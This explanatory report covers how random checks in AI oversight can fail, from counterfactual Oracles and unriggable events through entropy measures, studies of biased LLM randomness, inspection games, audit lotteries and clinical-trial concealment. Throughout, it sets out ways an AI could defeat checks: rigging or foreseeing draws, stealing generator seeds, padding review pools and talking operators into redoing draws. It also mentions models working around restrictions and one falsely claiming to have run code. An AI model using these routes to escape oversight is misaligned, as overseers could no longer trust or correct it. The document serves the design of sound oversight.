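# What it takes for a safety-critical random event to lie outside an AI's influence

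## What the coin flip does, and what influence over it means

Some methods of overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) system depend on chance. A developer who cannot check everything the system produces can check a random sample, and if the system cannot tell which pieces will be checked, it has the same reason to do all of them well. A *draw* is a use of randomness to settle a question that bears on safety, such as which pieces to check. An AI has *influence* over a draw if its behaviour changes the probability of an outcome. It has *foreknowledge* if it knows the outcome, or can predict it better than chance, before the behaviour that the draw is supposed to govern. Either one can make an oversight method fail even if all its other parts work.

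### An Oracle that answers as if nobody will read it

In the safety literature, an *Oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions, but its answers still affect the world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company may go bankrupt because of it, and the system is then scored as fully accurate. A more capable Oracle might write answers that persuade its operators to release it.

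In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed the *counterfactual Oracle* to remove this incentive. Each time the Oracle answers a question, a random event E, which they call an erasure, happens with some small probability. If E happens, no human ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores the answer and scores it against the true value once that is known. If E does not happen, the Oracle gets a reward of zero, and the operators shut it down before reading its answer.

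Let F be the quantity in question, o the Oracle's answer, and I_E a number that equals 1 if E happens and 0 if it does not. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o).

S is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. A common one is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². If people read the answer, the Oracle gets zero reward whatever it wrote, so a manipulative answer gains it nothing. Its reward depends on its answer only when E happens, and then nobody reads the answer, so the answer cannot affect F. The Oracle therefore does best by reporting the expected value of F given E.

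Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In erased episodes, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. In the others, the prediction was published and was partly self-confirming. The profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure, so a company due to make 6, with a published prediction of 6, made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on erased episodes but not on published ones, because it was predicting the profits companies would make if its predictions were not published.

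Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to this. Anyone who asks a question intending to read the reply is not in a world where nobody reads it, so the answer describes the wrong world wherever the outcome depends on what readers believe. The objection is correct, and the company experiment supports it. It doesn't apply to questions like next week's rainfall, which is the same whether or not anyone reads the reply. It therefore limits the usefulness of some answers, but it doesn't undermine the safety argument.

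Some designs keep the hypothetical without a real coin flip, so they have no physical draw to protect. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an Oracle whose erasures happen only inside its planning model, where people always see a blank screen. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking a purely predictive AI for the probability of an event on the assumption that its output is deleted at once. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) has the predictor model the effects of publishing a prediction while keeping those effects out of its training signal. The first two designs lack evidence about their hypotheticals. Holtman points out that the learning system must predict what people do with a blank screen when its records contain no blank screens. Real erasures would supply such cases, but the coin flip that triggers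 them would have to be guarded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that any probability could pass as valid if the hypothetical contradicts the training data.

### Where the argument breaks

The Oracle's expected reward for an answer o is the probability of E if it gives that answer, times the expected score if E then happens. The safety argument is only about the second factor, which is valid as long as the first is the same for every answer.

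Suppose an accurate answer would score 10 and a distorted one 5, and erasure has a 1% chance either way. The expected rewards are 0.10 for the accurate answer and 0.05 for the distorted one. Now suppose that the distorted answer, by whatever route, raises the chance of erasure to 3%. Its expected reward rises to 0.15, which is more than the accurate answer's. With a rule whose scores are never positive, such as minus the squared error, the zero for an unerased answer is the best possible result, so the Oracle gains by making erasure rarer. In both cases the Oracle can gain by choosing an answer for its effect on E, so the answer may not be its best estimate of F.

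Foreknowledge does damage even when the odds of erasure don't change. Suppose erasure happens in exactly 1% of episodes, but the Oracle can tell beforehand which ones. When it knows an episode will be erased, it answers accurately. When it knows an episode won't be erased, its reward is zero whatever it writes, so accurate, careless and manipulative answers all score the same. The reward then neither encourages nor discourages manipulation in the only answers that people read. The scorer sees only the erased episodes, so its records will contain only accurate answers.

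Many schemes work this way. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, observes that an erasure amounts to choosing the current episode for training after the system has answered. If the system cannot predict this choice, it cannot behave differently in training and in use. In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, Paul Christiano describes a system that flips a coin with perhaps a 0.001% chance of heads whenever it needs human feedback. It consults a human only on heads, and the feedback may come long after the decision. Either way, the system predicts what the human would say if consulted and uses that prediction. Random checks of an AI's work and unannounced inspections of places where people build or run AI also rely on a known chance of scrutiny at an unknown time.

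Even partial foreknowledge of random checks can make it worthwhile for an AI to risk the penalty. Suppose an AI gains 1 point by cutting a corner and loses 200 if a checker catches it. With a 1% chance of a check, the expected loss is 2 points, which outweighs the gain. If the AI can identify days when the chance is only 0.1%, the expected loss on those days falls to 0.2 points, and cutting the corner becomes worthwhile.

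A sound random draw does not make any of these schemes safe by itself. Wei Dai lists several problems that would remain even with a perfect coin, including that training may produce a system that pursues something other than its score on the current episode. Learning from rare checks is also slow. In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano calculates that if a learner gets feedback on a random 1% of its decisions, it makes about 99 uncorrected bad decisions for each one that is corrected.

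### Riggable and unriggable events

The requirement that an AI be unable to change the odds has an exact form, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, set out for an agent that takes turns with its environment. The agent observes, acts, observes again, and so on for a fixed number of turns. The record up to any point is a *history*, h. A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives, for each history, the probabilities of the agent's next actions. An event X has an indicator I_X, which assigns to every complete history the probability that X happened in it: 1 if it certainly did, 0 if it certainly did not, something in between if the record leaves the matter open. Write I_X^π(h) for the expected value of I_X when the history so far is h and the agent follows π from there on. Then X is *unriggable* if

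I_X^π(h) = I_X^π′(h) for every history h and all policies π and π′,

and riggable otherwise.

The definition has to cover every history, because a draw is still riggable if the AI cannot bias it at the outset but can nudge it after seeing half of the bits that go into it.

The paper's running example is a robot at a concert venue, which works first at the door and then at the bar. Half the guests are old enough to drink, and each guest has a two-in-three chance of looking their true age group. At the door the robot can hand out an "18 and over" wristband, refuse one, or ask for identification, which loses it 1 point. There is then a 1 in 100 chance that a human checks the guest's identification, corrects the wristband if it is wrong, and fines the robot 1 point for the error. At the bar the robot earns 1 point for serving a guest who has a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest who has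 none.

An honest robot gives wristbands to the guests who look old enough. It is wrong about a third of the time, and a human catches one error in a hundred, so it loses an average of 1/300 of a point per guest in fines. Half the guests get a wristband and buy a drink, so the robot's expected total per guest is 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300 of a point.

A robot that gives everyone a wristband does far better. Half of its guests are underage, and a human catches one in a hundred of those, so for one guest in 200 the robot loses the sale and pays a 1-point fine. It makes 1 point on each of the others. Its expected total per guest is 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100. The probability of the event "this guest has a wristband" has risen from 1/2 to 199/200 because the robot profits from that event.

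The human check in this story is properly random, with a chance of 1 in 100 whatever the robot does. It fails to deter the robot because the robot's points depend on a different event, which the robot controls. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose giving the robot its points, at the door and at the bar, only if a human happened to check that guest. Among checked guests who look old enough, handing out a wristband then earns a third of a point on average, and refusing one earns nothing. For those who look too young, a wristband loses a third of a point on average, so the robot goes back to giving wristbands only to guests who look old enough.

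This is the counterfactual Oracle again, and the general result behind both shows where unriggability enters. Let Z be the event that nobody checks, and pay the agent a constant c if Z happens and its ordinary reward if it does not. After a history h, the expected payment under a policy is

c × P(Z | h) + P(not Z | h) × V,

where V is the ordinary reward that the policy can expect given that Z does not happen. If Z is unriggable, the two probabilities are the same for every policy, so only V separates a good policy from a bad one, and the agent behaves as though Z were impossible. It acts as if someone always checks. If Z is riggable, the probabilities vary with the policy too, and the agent may do better by working on them than on V.

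### Uninfluenceable processes

An event can be unriggable and still leave room for manipulation. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what their reward is while they are already pursuing it. In one example, a fair coin decides whether the agent plays a chess game as White, with a reward if White wins, or as Black, with a reward if Black wins. Before the flip, the agent may swap the two rewards but not the sides. The chance of ending up with the reward for a White win is 1/2 whether it swaps or not, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps, because it is then rewarded for losing, and losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

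Their stronger condition rules this out. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions may reveal but cannot alter. Formally, there must be a probability distribution over rewards that depends only on the environment, and averaging it over the environments the agent still considers possible must give back the process. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds, in expectation, only if the set of possible environments is rich enough.

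The difference is easiest to see in their story of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one uncovers a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the child can pick a career by picking a parent, and the process is riggable. If each parent's answer is an independent fair coin flip, the choice of parent doesn't change the odds, so the process is unriggable. But that choice still determines the outcome when the parents would give different answers.

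In a simulated version of that last case, the mother's answer was defined as correct, but the agent learned to ask the father because he stood closer. Judged by the mother's answer, it earned 2.45 on average, compared with 5.0 for an agent tied to her answer. Letting an AI choose which of two fair coins decides a draw is the same mistake as letting this agent choose which parent to ask.

### Four ways to lose a draw

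The definition of unriggability rules out changing the odds, but not knowing the outcome in advance. Suppose the AI sees a fair coin land heads before it acts. From that history on, the probability of heads is 1 under every policy, so the coin is unriggable. But if the AI has learned from the coin that nobody will check, then P(not Z | h) is zero, V drops out of the payment formula above, and every policy earns the same c. The stronger condition does not rule this out either. Armstrong and colleagues give an instruction written in an envelope an hour ago as an example of something an agent cannot influence, but an agent could still read it. Secrecy and timing are therefore separate requirements, and proving that the AI cannot rig the draw does not establish either of them.

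A fair and secret coin can also fail if somebody can choose whether its outcome counts. *Humans get different counterfactuals* considers a safety method in which an AI must, with some tiny probability, fail to switch on. When this happens, the people in charge may find it embarrassing and switch the AI on anyway. If operators redo a 1% draw once whenever it comes up "check", the real chance of a check is 0.01%, and an AI that can talk them into redoing it influences the outcome without affecting the coin. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly warn against putting the same question to a second Oracle after an erasure, because the first could anticipate this, and its best answer would then assume that people read the second one's reply. A commenter on Wei Dai's post adds that separate organisations could accidentally cause this problem for each other if each runs its own Oracle with its own coin,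 because when one answer is erased the public still reads the others.

The last failure is in the pool that items are drawn from. If a reviewer picks 10 items at random from a list of 100, each item has a 10% chance of review. If the AI can pad the list to 1,000 with trivial items, the chance falls to 1%, even though the picking is still fair. A badly built pool can do the same harm without padding. In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano imagines an AI that must say whether the number of primes up to 8,000 is odd or even. A checking process repeatedly splits the range in half and follows one half at random, until it reaches a single number that a human can check. If the AI is wrong about only one number, its final answer is wrong, and the process misses the error with probability 7,999/8,000.

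### Putting numbers on unpredictability

Real sources of randomness are never perfectly fair coins, so people who build draws need to measure how unpredictable their sources are. *Min-entropy* measures this using only the probability of the most likely outcome, which is the best single guess. A source has k bits of min-entropy if its most likely outcome has a probability of 1 in 2^k. A fair coin has 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time has −log₂ 0.6, or about 0.74 bits. Ten independent flips of that coin have about 7.4 bits, since the most likely sequence, all heads, has a probability of about 1 in 165. The better-known Shannon entropy averages over all outcomes and gives the 60% coin 0.97 bits, which overstates how hard the coin is for an adversary to guess.

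Min-entropy also depends on what the guesser knows, so it accounts for foreknowledge. A string of digits on a public web page has zero min-entropy for an AI that has read the page, even if the digits are perfectly balanced.

The *statistical distance* between a real draw and the ideal one is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For the 60% coin and a fair coin, it is 0.1. If an event has probability p under the ideal draw, its probability under the real draw differs from p by at most the statistical distance. This bound can be too weak for rare events. With a distance of 0.01, a check that should happen 1% of the time could never happen. The acceptable distance therefore depends on the probabilities a scheme relies on and on the stakes.

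An *entropy source* is the physical or system process that produces the unpredictable bits, and *raw bits* are its output before any processing. A noisy circuit that gives 1,000 raw bits a second, each of them independently a 1 with probability 60%, supplies about 737 bits of min-entropy a second. This figure depends on the bits being independent. If the circuit instead repeated its first bit 1,000 times, all 1,000 bits together would hold only 0.74 bits of min-entropy.

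An *extractor* is a function that turns such imperfect input into output close to uniform. The simplest case takes two independent flips of the 60% coin and records whether they match. They match with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the distance from a fair coin falls from 0.1 to 0.02. This works only because the flips are independent, and no single fixed function works for all sources. Any function from two-bit strings to one bit must give at least two of the four strings the same output. A source that picks evenly between those two strings has a full bit of min-entropy, but the function gives the same output for both, so none of that randomness remains. Extractors therefore usually also take an *extractor seed*, a short random string, independent of the source, that selects which function to apply. For example, the seed could choose evenly between outputting the first bit, the second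 bit, or whether the two bits differ. If the source picks evenly between any two strings, two of these three functions give different outputs for them and so produce a fair bit.

A *deterministic generator* is an algorithm that stretches a secret starting value, the *generator seed*, into a long stream that looks random to anyone without the seed. It adds no unpredictability of its own. A three-bit seed can produce at most eight streams, so someone who knows the algorithm can try all eight, compare them with the first few outputs, and often predict the rest. A 256-bit seed allows up to 2^256 streams, far too many to try, and the protection is then a *computational guarantee*, which holds only if some mathematical problem is too hard for the adversary. An *information-theoretic guarantee* holds against unlimited computing power, but no generator can give one for a stream longer than its seed.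 An AI that obtains the seed needs almost no computing power to gain foreknowledge of every draw the generator will make from it.

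## Stating what the AI can reach and how much bias the scheme can bear

Whether an event is unriggable depends on what the AI can do, since a policy can only use actions that the agent has. A coin can be unriggable for a system that only writes text, but become riggable when the same system gets permission to run commands, which might let it obtain the generator's seed or tilt the draw in some other way. Anyone who claims that a draw is beyond an AI's influence therefore has to say first what the AI can do.

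### Levels of reach

At the lowest level of access, the AI only sends text. It can't touch the machine that makes the draw, but its text could persuade people to repeat a draw, postpone it or skip the check. The text may also feed into the draw. If software selects items for review using a number computed from their contents, an AI that knows the formula can choose its wording to influence the result.

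An AI that runs code on the machine that makes the draw has more access. It may be able to read the generator's seed, see the list of selected items before anyone acts on it, or interrupt the program to make it restart. Operators normally isolate programs from each other to prevent this, but the isolation itself relies on software, and AI systems have become good at finding flaws in software.

An AI that wrote or maintains the code could influence the draw without having access on the day, through a weakness it left in the code months earlier, on purpose or by mistake. This kind of reach doesn't always include the previous one, since an AI may write the program and never run on the machine that uses it.

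An AI has the widest reach when it can act through people or equipment. It might instruct a contractor, order replacement parts, or control the power and cooling of the room where a physical entropy source runs. Software review does not address these routes.

The AI's reach has to include everything that might act on its behalf. If people check the work of one copy of a model while another copy maintains the checking software, the two copies together can change the code that runs the draw. Official permissions are a poor guide to reach because models sometimes exceed them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of case in which the company's model Claude worked around a restriction or acted where it should not have. It is safer to plan for at least one more level of reach than the AI is supposed to have.

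The AI's beliefs about its reach also matter. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove their results for an agent that has an accurate model of the world. If the agent's model is wrong, they note, designers must apply the methods to that model and not to the true one. A lottery drum in a locked room may be out of the AI's reach, but an AI that wrongly expects certain phrases to change the result has a reason to put those phrases in its work.

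### Why the AI cannot supply the randomness

Asking the AI to pick at random which of its items a human will check puts the draw within its influence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and an ordinary program then picks one using random numbers. The random numbers come from outside the model, but the model sets the odds. Recent experiments show that these odds are biased even when the model has nothing to gain.

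Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the odds directly from the internal probabilities of open-weight models, which anyone can inspect. The prompt asked for a random whole number between 1 and some limit. Ansari compared 15 base models, which have learned to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. The instruction-trained version was further from uniform in every pair. With a limit of 30, the base version of Google's gemma-3-4b was at a statistical distance of 0.135 from a fair draw, and the instruction-trained version was at 0.966, almost the largest distance possible. When Ansari began the model's reply with "Answer:", it gave the number 17 with a probability that rounds to 1. That draw had almost no min-entropy, compared with 4.9 bits for a fair draw from 30 numbers. The same analysis of 200,000 draws from an ordinary cryptographic generator gave a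 distance of 0.004.

Researchers can usually test closed models only by asking the same question many times, and the results are no better. In *Bongard* (2026), eight chat models answered 18 questions that called for a fair random choice, 40 times each. Asked to flip a coin, four models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.7, said "heads" every time. Asked to roll a ten-sided die, seven of the eight answered 7 at least 95% of the time.

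The odds also shift with the language of the request. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked seven models for 50 coin tosses in each of four languages, with reasoning switched off. GPT 5.1 gave 84% heads in English and 54% in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave one side at least 90% of the time in every language, heads in French and tails in the other three. In 50 tosses, a fair coin could easily give 54% heads but would almost never give 84%. So whoever words the request has some control over the draw.

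In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) went beyond coins and dice and tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions. They asked each model for one number per call, in 1,000 separate calls for each distribution. Ten of the models failed the statistical test on every distribution, and the eleventh passed only for a coin weighted 70 to 30. The models did somewhat better when they wrote all 1,000 numbers in a single reply, because they could see their earlier numbers and compensate. The best model then passed 40% of the tests.

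Compensating for earlier picks makes the totals more even, but it gives anyone who knows those picks a clue to the next one. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) saw this in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* when they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all its previous picks from the digits 0 to 9. Its picks became reasonably even overall, but it tended to avoid the digits it had just used.

Attempts to make models sample at the right odds have had limited success. Gu and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output probabilities more even, but the samples still failed the tests. At extreme settings the models also stopped following the requested format. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked four older models for ones and zeros at 101 target probabilities and varied how they described the target. With Llama 3.1 70B, the average error was about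 25 percentage points under one wording and 12 under another, and no wording was best for every model. They then supplied random bits from outside and had the model accept or reject each one, which reduced its average error to about 6 points. That error is still as large as the entire check rate of a scheme that checks 6% of items.

These failures might just be incompetence. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports a bias that is more worrying for oversight. The researchers had models rate 100 leisure activities, then asked the same models in new conversations to choose completely at random between two of them for a group of friends. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model chose it was 0.82. The researchers then gave the model a tool that returned the current time to a millionth of a second, enough for a fair choice. The correlation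 fell only to 0.53, because the model often decided what the digits meant after seeing them. With a coin-flip tool it fell to 0.14, perhaps because "heads means the first option" is such an obvious rule that the model rarely used another.

Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias in this test at their highest reasoning setting, so the problem is not built into every language model. The ratings may also partly reflect what a model judges good for the user. Even so, the clock result suggests that a fair random value gives no protection if the AI can choose how to interpret it, so whoever designs a draw has to fix the rule for interpreting the value before it is known.

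A model's own account of how it chose is not evidence either. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) collected 75,600 random numbers from six older models and could read the reasoning of one, DeepSeek-R1, which often proposed running a random-number function in Python. In many cases it claimed to have run the function, although it could not run code.

Models are better at using randomness than at producing it. Gu and colleagues found that strong models could turn a random value supplied from outside into a sample from a simple distribution. An ordinary program can do that too and is far easier to test. *Bongard* introduces a model that assigns a probability of exactly 0.500 to each side of a coin, but a separate process still has to make the flip.

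### When cheating pays

Once the draw has an outside source, the next question is how much bias it can have before the scheme fails. Suppose each item has a probability p of a check. An AI that cheats on an item gains G if nobody checks it and loses L if somebody does, and honest work scores zero. Cheating pays when

(1 − p)G > pL,

which is the same as p < G / (G + L).

If the AI gains G = 1 from undetected cheating and loses L = 19 when caught, cheating breaks even at a check rate of 1/20, or 5%. A 6% rate is enough to deter it, because the average payoff from cheating is then 0.94 − 0.06 × 19 = −0.20. But this leaves a margin of only one percentage point. If the AI can lower the rate by two points, to 4%, the average payoff becomes 0.96 − 0.04 × 19 = +0.20.

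This assumes a check always catches the problem. If reviewers miss one bad item in five, a 6% check rate gives only a 4.8% chance of being caught, and cheating is worthwhile even without tampering.

The threshold also explains why the 1% check was weak against the wristband robot in Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert example. The robot stands to gain 1 point or lose 1 point on each underage guest, so its threshold is 50%, far above 1%.

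A designer can choose p, but nobody can measure precisely what a violation is worth to an AI. If G were 2 instead of 1 in the first example, the threshold would rise from 5% to about 9.5%, and the 6% rate would fail even if the draw were unbiased. The allowance for bias should therefore be much smaller than the allowance for misjudging G and L.

### How bias adds up

Let e be the statistical distance between the real draw and the ideal one. No event's probability differs between the two by more than e. In the example with a 6% check rate and a 5% threshold, any e below 0.01 keeps the check rate above the threshold, so cheating still doesn't benefit the AI.

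The distances add up over many draws. If each draw is within e of ideal whatever happened in the earlier ones, the probability of any event that depends on n draws changes by at most ne. The distance for one draw is enough for deterring cheating on a single item, but a promise about a whole series needs the total. If a scheme makes a million draws and can accept a change of one in a thousand in total, e must be no more than one in a billion.

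A constant bias usually does less harm than this bound allows. A coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time has e = 0.001, and 10,000 independent tosses are at a distance of only about 0.08 from 10,000 fair ones. The bound ne is 10, which sets no limit because the distance cannot exceed 1. Rare faults come much closer to the bound. If a generator works perfectly except for an exploitable fault that occurs with probability e at each draw, the chance of at least one fault in n draws is nearly ne when ne is small.

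A shortfall of min-entropy, by contrast, can multiply an event's probability. If a perfect draw picks evenly among 2^m outcomes and the real source has only m − d bits of min-entropy, no outcome can be more than 2^d times as likely as it should be. The same limit applies to any event, because an event is a set of outcomes. For example, if an AI can evade detection only by guessing a secret 20-bit code, its chance with a perfect source is about one in a million. With 3 bits missing, its chance is at most about eight in a million.

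This limits how much likelier an event can become, but it doesn't stop an event from becoming impossible. Suppose 1% of outcomes trigger a check, and the source never produces any of them but picks evenly among the rest. Each remaining outcome is 1/0.99 times as likely as it should be, so a shortfall of log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits, is enough to remove the check altogether.

Dodis and Yu (2013), in *Overcoming Weak Expectations*, study the same asymmetry in cryptography. In an *unpredictability application*, such as a digital signature, an attacker should almost never succeed. If the secret key is missing d bits of min-entropy, the attacker's chance of success grows by a factor of at most 2^d. In an *indistinguishability application*, such as encryption, the attacker tries to tell two cases apart and should do hardly better than a coin toss. Limiting the increase to a factor of two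 gives no protection there, because the chance of success could still rise from one half to one.

For example, suppose a sender hides each bit of a message by flipping it whenever the matching bit of a random key is 1. If the first key bit is always 0, the key lacks only one bit of randomness, but anyone can read the first bit of the message. This application cannot tolerate missing randomness, although some other indistinguishability applications can, with a weaker guarantee.

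A random check has the same weakness as that encryption. The dangerous event is that no check happens, which already has a probability of 99% when the check rate is 1%. Multiplying 99% by 2^d gives a number above 1 even for small d, and such a bound rules nothing out. In the example with a 6% rate and a 5% threshold, the probability of no check may rise from 0.94 to at most 0.95, which allows a shortfall of only about 0.015 bits. Condensers, which concentrate unpredictability without making it uniform, can therefore be good enough for a secret that an AI has to guess, but a random check needs a small statistical distance.

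### Foreknowledge defeats any check rate

Suppose the AI knows which items people will check. It does those honestly and cheats on the others, so it gains (1 − p)G per item on average and never incurs the penalty. At a check rate of 90%, it still cheats on one item in ten. Raising L makes no difference, and only checking everything would stop it. As with the Oracle that can foresee erasures, the records would show nothing wrong.

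At a 6% check rate, even a weak clue can bring the chance of a check below the 5% threshold. The odds of a check start at 6 to 94, so a sign about 1.22 times as common on unchecked items as on checked ones is enough. If a reviewer answers messages a little more slowly on days with checks, a prompt reply could be such a sign.

The rules of some draws let an AI predict later outcomes. Suppose a scheme checks exactly one randomly chosen item in every batch of ten, and the AI learns of each check as soon as it happens. Each item starts with a 10% chance of being checked, but after the check the AI knows that it can safely cheat on the rest of the batch. On average that is 4.5 of the ten items, or nearly half the work, even though nobody has tampered with the source of randomness.

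### Inspection games

Since the 1960s, game theorists have analysed the contest between an inspector and someone with a reason to cheat, starting with arms control. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) survey the field in *Inspection Games*.

In the simplest version, both sides choose at the same time. If the inspector always checked, the other side would behave and the checks would be wasted, but if the inspector never checked, the other side would always cheat. The only stable result is for both to act at random. The inspector checks at exactly the threshold rate, G / (G + L), and the other side cheats just often enough to make a check worth its cost. If a check costs 1 and prevents 100 in damage when there is a violation, the cheating rate is 1%.

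An inspector who can publicly commit to a rate does better than one who cannot. If the threshold is 5% and the inspector credibly announces 6%, the other side's best response is never to cheat. Michael Maschler worked out this advantage of inspector leadership in the 1960s. The operators of an oversight scheme can therefore publish the check rate, and they gain by doing so if publication makes the rate believable. They need to keep only the result of each draw secret.

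When inspections are spread over several targets, an attacker can also look for the least protected one. To test this, Gu and colleagues told a model in 1,024 separate calls that it was a security agent and had to inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an adaptive attacker couldn't exploit its choices. With a fair draw, an attack on any server succeeds 75% of the time. But Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected one server in 70% of calls and another in about 30%, and almost never inspected the other two. An attacker who had noticed this and chose the least-inspected server would succeed 99.9% of the time. For the three Gemini models in the test, the figure ranged from 96.6% to 99.9%.

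Of these studies of models, this experiment is the closest to a real inspection scheme, although the attacker was only a calculation based on the observed frequencies. The prompt explained exactly why equal probabilities mattered. An AI overseer that understands the right strategy still needs an outside source of randomness to carry it out.

### Public lotteries and sealed envelopes

In 2003, Brazil's federal comptroller's office began choosing municipalities across the country by lottery and sending auditors to examine how they had spent federal money. It held the draws in public alongside the national lottery, so a mayor had little chance of predicting or influencing the result.

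*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities that had been audited before with others undergoing their first audit. The lottery had chosen both groups, so they should have been alike in other ways. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and increased the likelihood of later legal action by 20%. In the paper's model, most of the reduction comes from officials expecting harsher non-electoral consequences for corruption, such as legal trouble.

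The 8% is the effect of having been audited. We can learn little from it about the effect of the lottery itself, since every municipality in the comparison was subject to the lottery. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, came closer to measuring the effect of the threat of an audit. In their experiment, the comptroller's office raised the annual risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points for a randomly chosen group of municipalities. Irregularities in public purchasing became less common there, but the quality of health services did not measurably improve. One plausible reason is that auditors can prove a rigged contract more easily than poor care. If so, this is a caution for AI oversight too, because random checks can deter only what the checker can recognise.

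Clinical trials offer evidence about how foreknowledge can undermine randomness. A trial assigns patients to treatments at random, but if the staff enrolling them can tell what the next assignment will be, they can hold back a frail patient until a more favourable one comes up. *Allocation concealment* means keeping the next assignment secret from these staff until the patient is in the trial. In *Subverting Randomization in Controlled Trials*, Schulz (1995) collected accounts of staff who got round it, for instance by holding sealed envelopes up to a bright light.

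Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues (1995), in *Empirical Evidence of Bias*, looked for the effect in 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses, which pool trials of the same treatment. Compared with trials that had adequate concealment, trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated the benefit of treatment by 41%, measured by odds ratios, and trials with unclear reports of their concealment exaggerated it by 30%.

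Later studies of more trials found smaller distortions. Wood, Egger and colleagues (2008), in *Empirical Evidence of Bias in Treatment Effect Estimates*, found that inadequate or unclear concealment was associated with treatment effects exaggerated by about 31% when the outcome was a matter of judgement, such as pain. For objective outcomes such as death, the exaggeration was about 9%, which could be due to chance. Savović, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of Reported Study Design Characteristics on Intervention Effect Estimates*, combined 1,973 trials and found an average exaggeration of 7%.

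Peeking is probably only part of the explanation. Teams that neglect concealment may neglect other precautions, and steering healthier patients towards one treatment should distort death rates as well as pain scores. So 41% is too high as a general estimate of foreknowledge's effect, but the later studies still suggest a distortion, even among professionals who mostly had no wish to wreck their own trials.

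Trials have also had the problem of predictable random assignments. To keep groups equal in size, many trials assign patients in blocks, for example two to each treatment in every four. Someone who knows the block size and the past assignments can always predict the fourth assignment in a block, and can predict the third when the first two match. This makes one third of all assignments predictable. Trial designers often vary the block size for this reason.

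### What carries over to an AI

The calculations about thresholds and foreknowledge also apply to an AI, since they depend only on payoffs and probabilities. The measured effects don't carry over, because the 8% fall in corruption reflects Brazilian courts, careers and reputations. An AI may respond to a check much more strongly than a mayor does, or not at all.

During training, the penalty L can be a lower score, which the training process uses to change the AI whether or not the AI anticipates the penalty. After training, a random check deters the AI only if it considers possible consequences, such as retraining or withdrawal from use, when it acts. A value of L chosen for training may therefore not be suitable once the AI is in use.

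An AI also gets far more practice than a mayor, who may face one audit in several years. Suppose people check 6% of items overall but only 4% of one class. If an AI finds out which of its items were checked, about 560 items of that class are enough for the difference to exceed twice the normal sampling error. A busy system could handle that many in a day, and copies that share information could do it sooner. An AI can therefore use a pattern that no human inspectee would notice to help predict checks.

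Deterrence also requires that operators can still impose the penalty after the violation. If an action would put the AI out of their control, they may be unable to penalize it after a later check. L is then zero and the threshold G / (G + L) is 100%, so random checks are not enough, and people would have to check every such action before it takes effect.

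## Choosing a physical source and estimating its unpredictability

An operator could decide whether to check an item by looking up a distant binary digit of pi. The AI cannot change that digit, so the event is unriggable, and the operator may not know the digit in advance. But the definition of pi determines the digit, so an AI with enough computing power could calculate it before starting on the item. A formula discovered in 1995 gives distant binary digits without calculating the earlier ones, so the AI wouldn't need memory to store those.

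Tomorrow's roll of a die is safer, because nobody today knows enough to calculate it. It may still not be random in the strictest sense. *Quantum Random Number Generator (QRNG)* (Haider, Saeed and colleagues, 2025) points out that a physicist who knew a coin's weight and starting position, the force of the hand and the speed of the wind could in principle predict how it lands. In practice, tiny errors in those measurements grow too quickly for such a prediction to work. According to standard quantum physics, quantum events such as radioactive decay are random even in the strictest sense, because no earlier fact determines when an atom will decay.

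For many draws, timing matters more than this last difference. If the AI hands over its work before anyone throws the die, it can't use a camera that predicts the landing from the throw to shape that work. But if someone rolls dice in the morning to seed a generator for the whole day, anyone who filmed the roll has the seed before the later draws.

### Dice

Each roll of a fair die has log₂ 6 (about 2.585) bits of min-entropy. Fifty independent rolls have about 129 bits, since there are 6^50 equally likely sequences. Forty-nine rolls have only 126.7 bits, so 50 is the smallest number that reaches 128, a common length for secret keys. A 256-bit seed takes 100 rolls.

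Real dice are slightly uneven, but this reduces their unpredictability only a little. If the most likely face comes up 20% of the time instead of 16.7%, each roll has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, and 50 rolls have 116. Six more rolls bring the total up to that of 50 rolls with fair dice.

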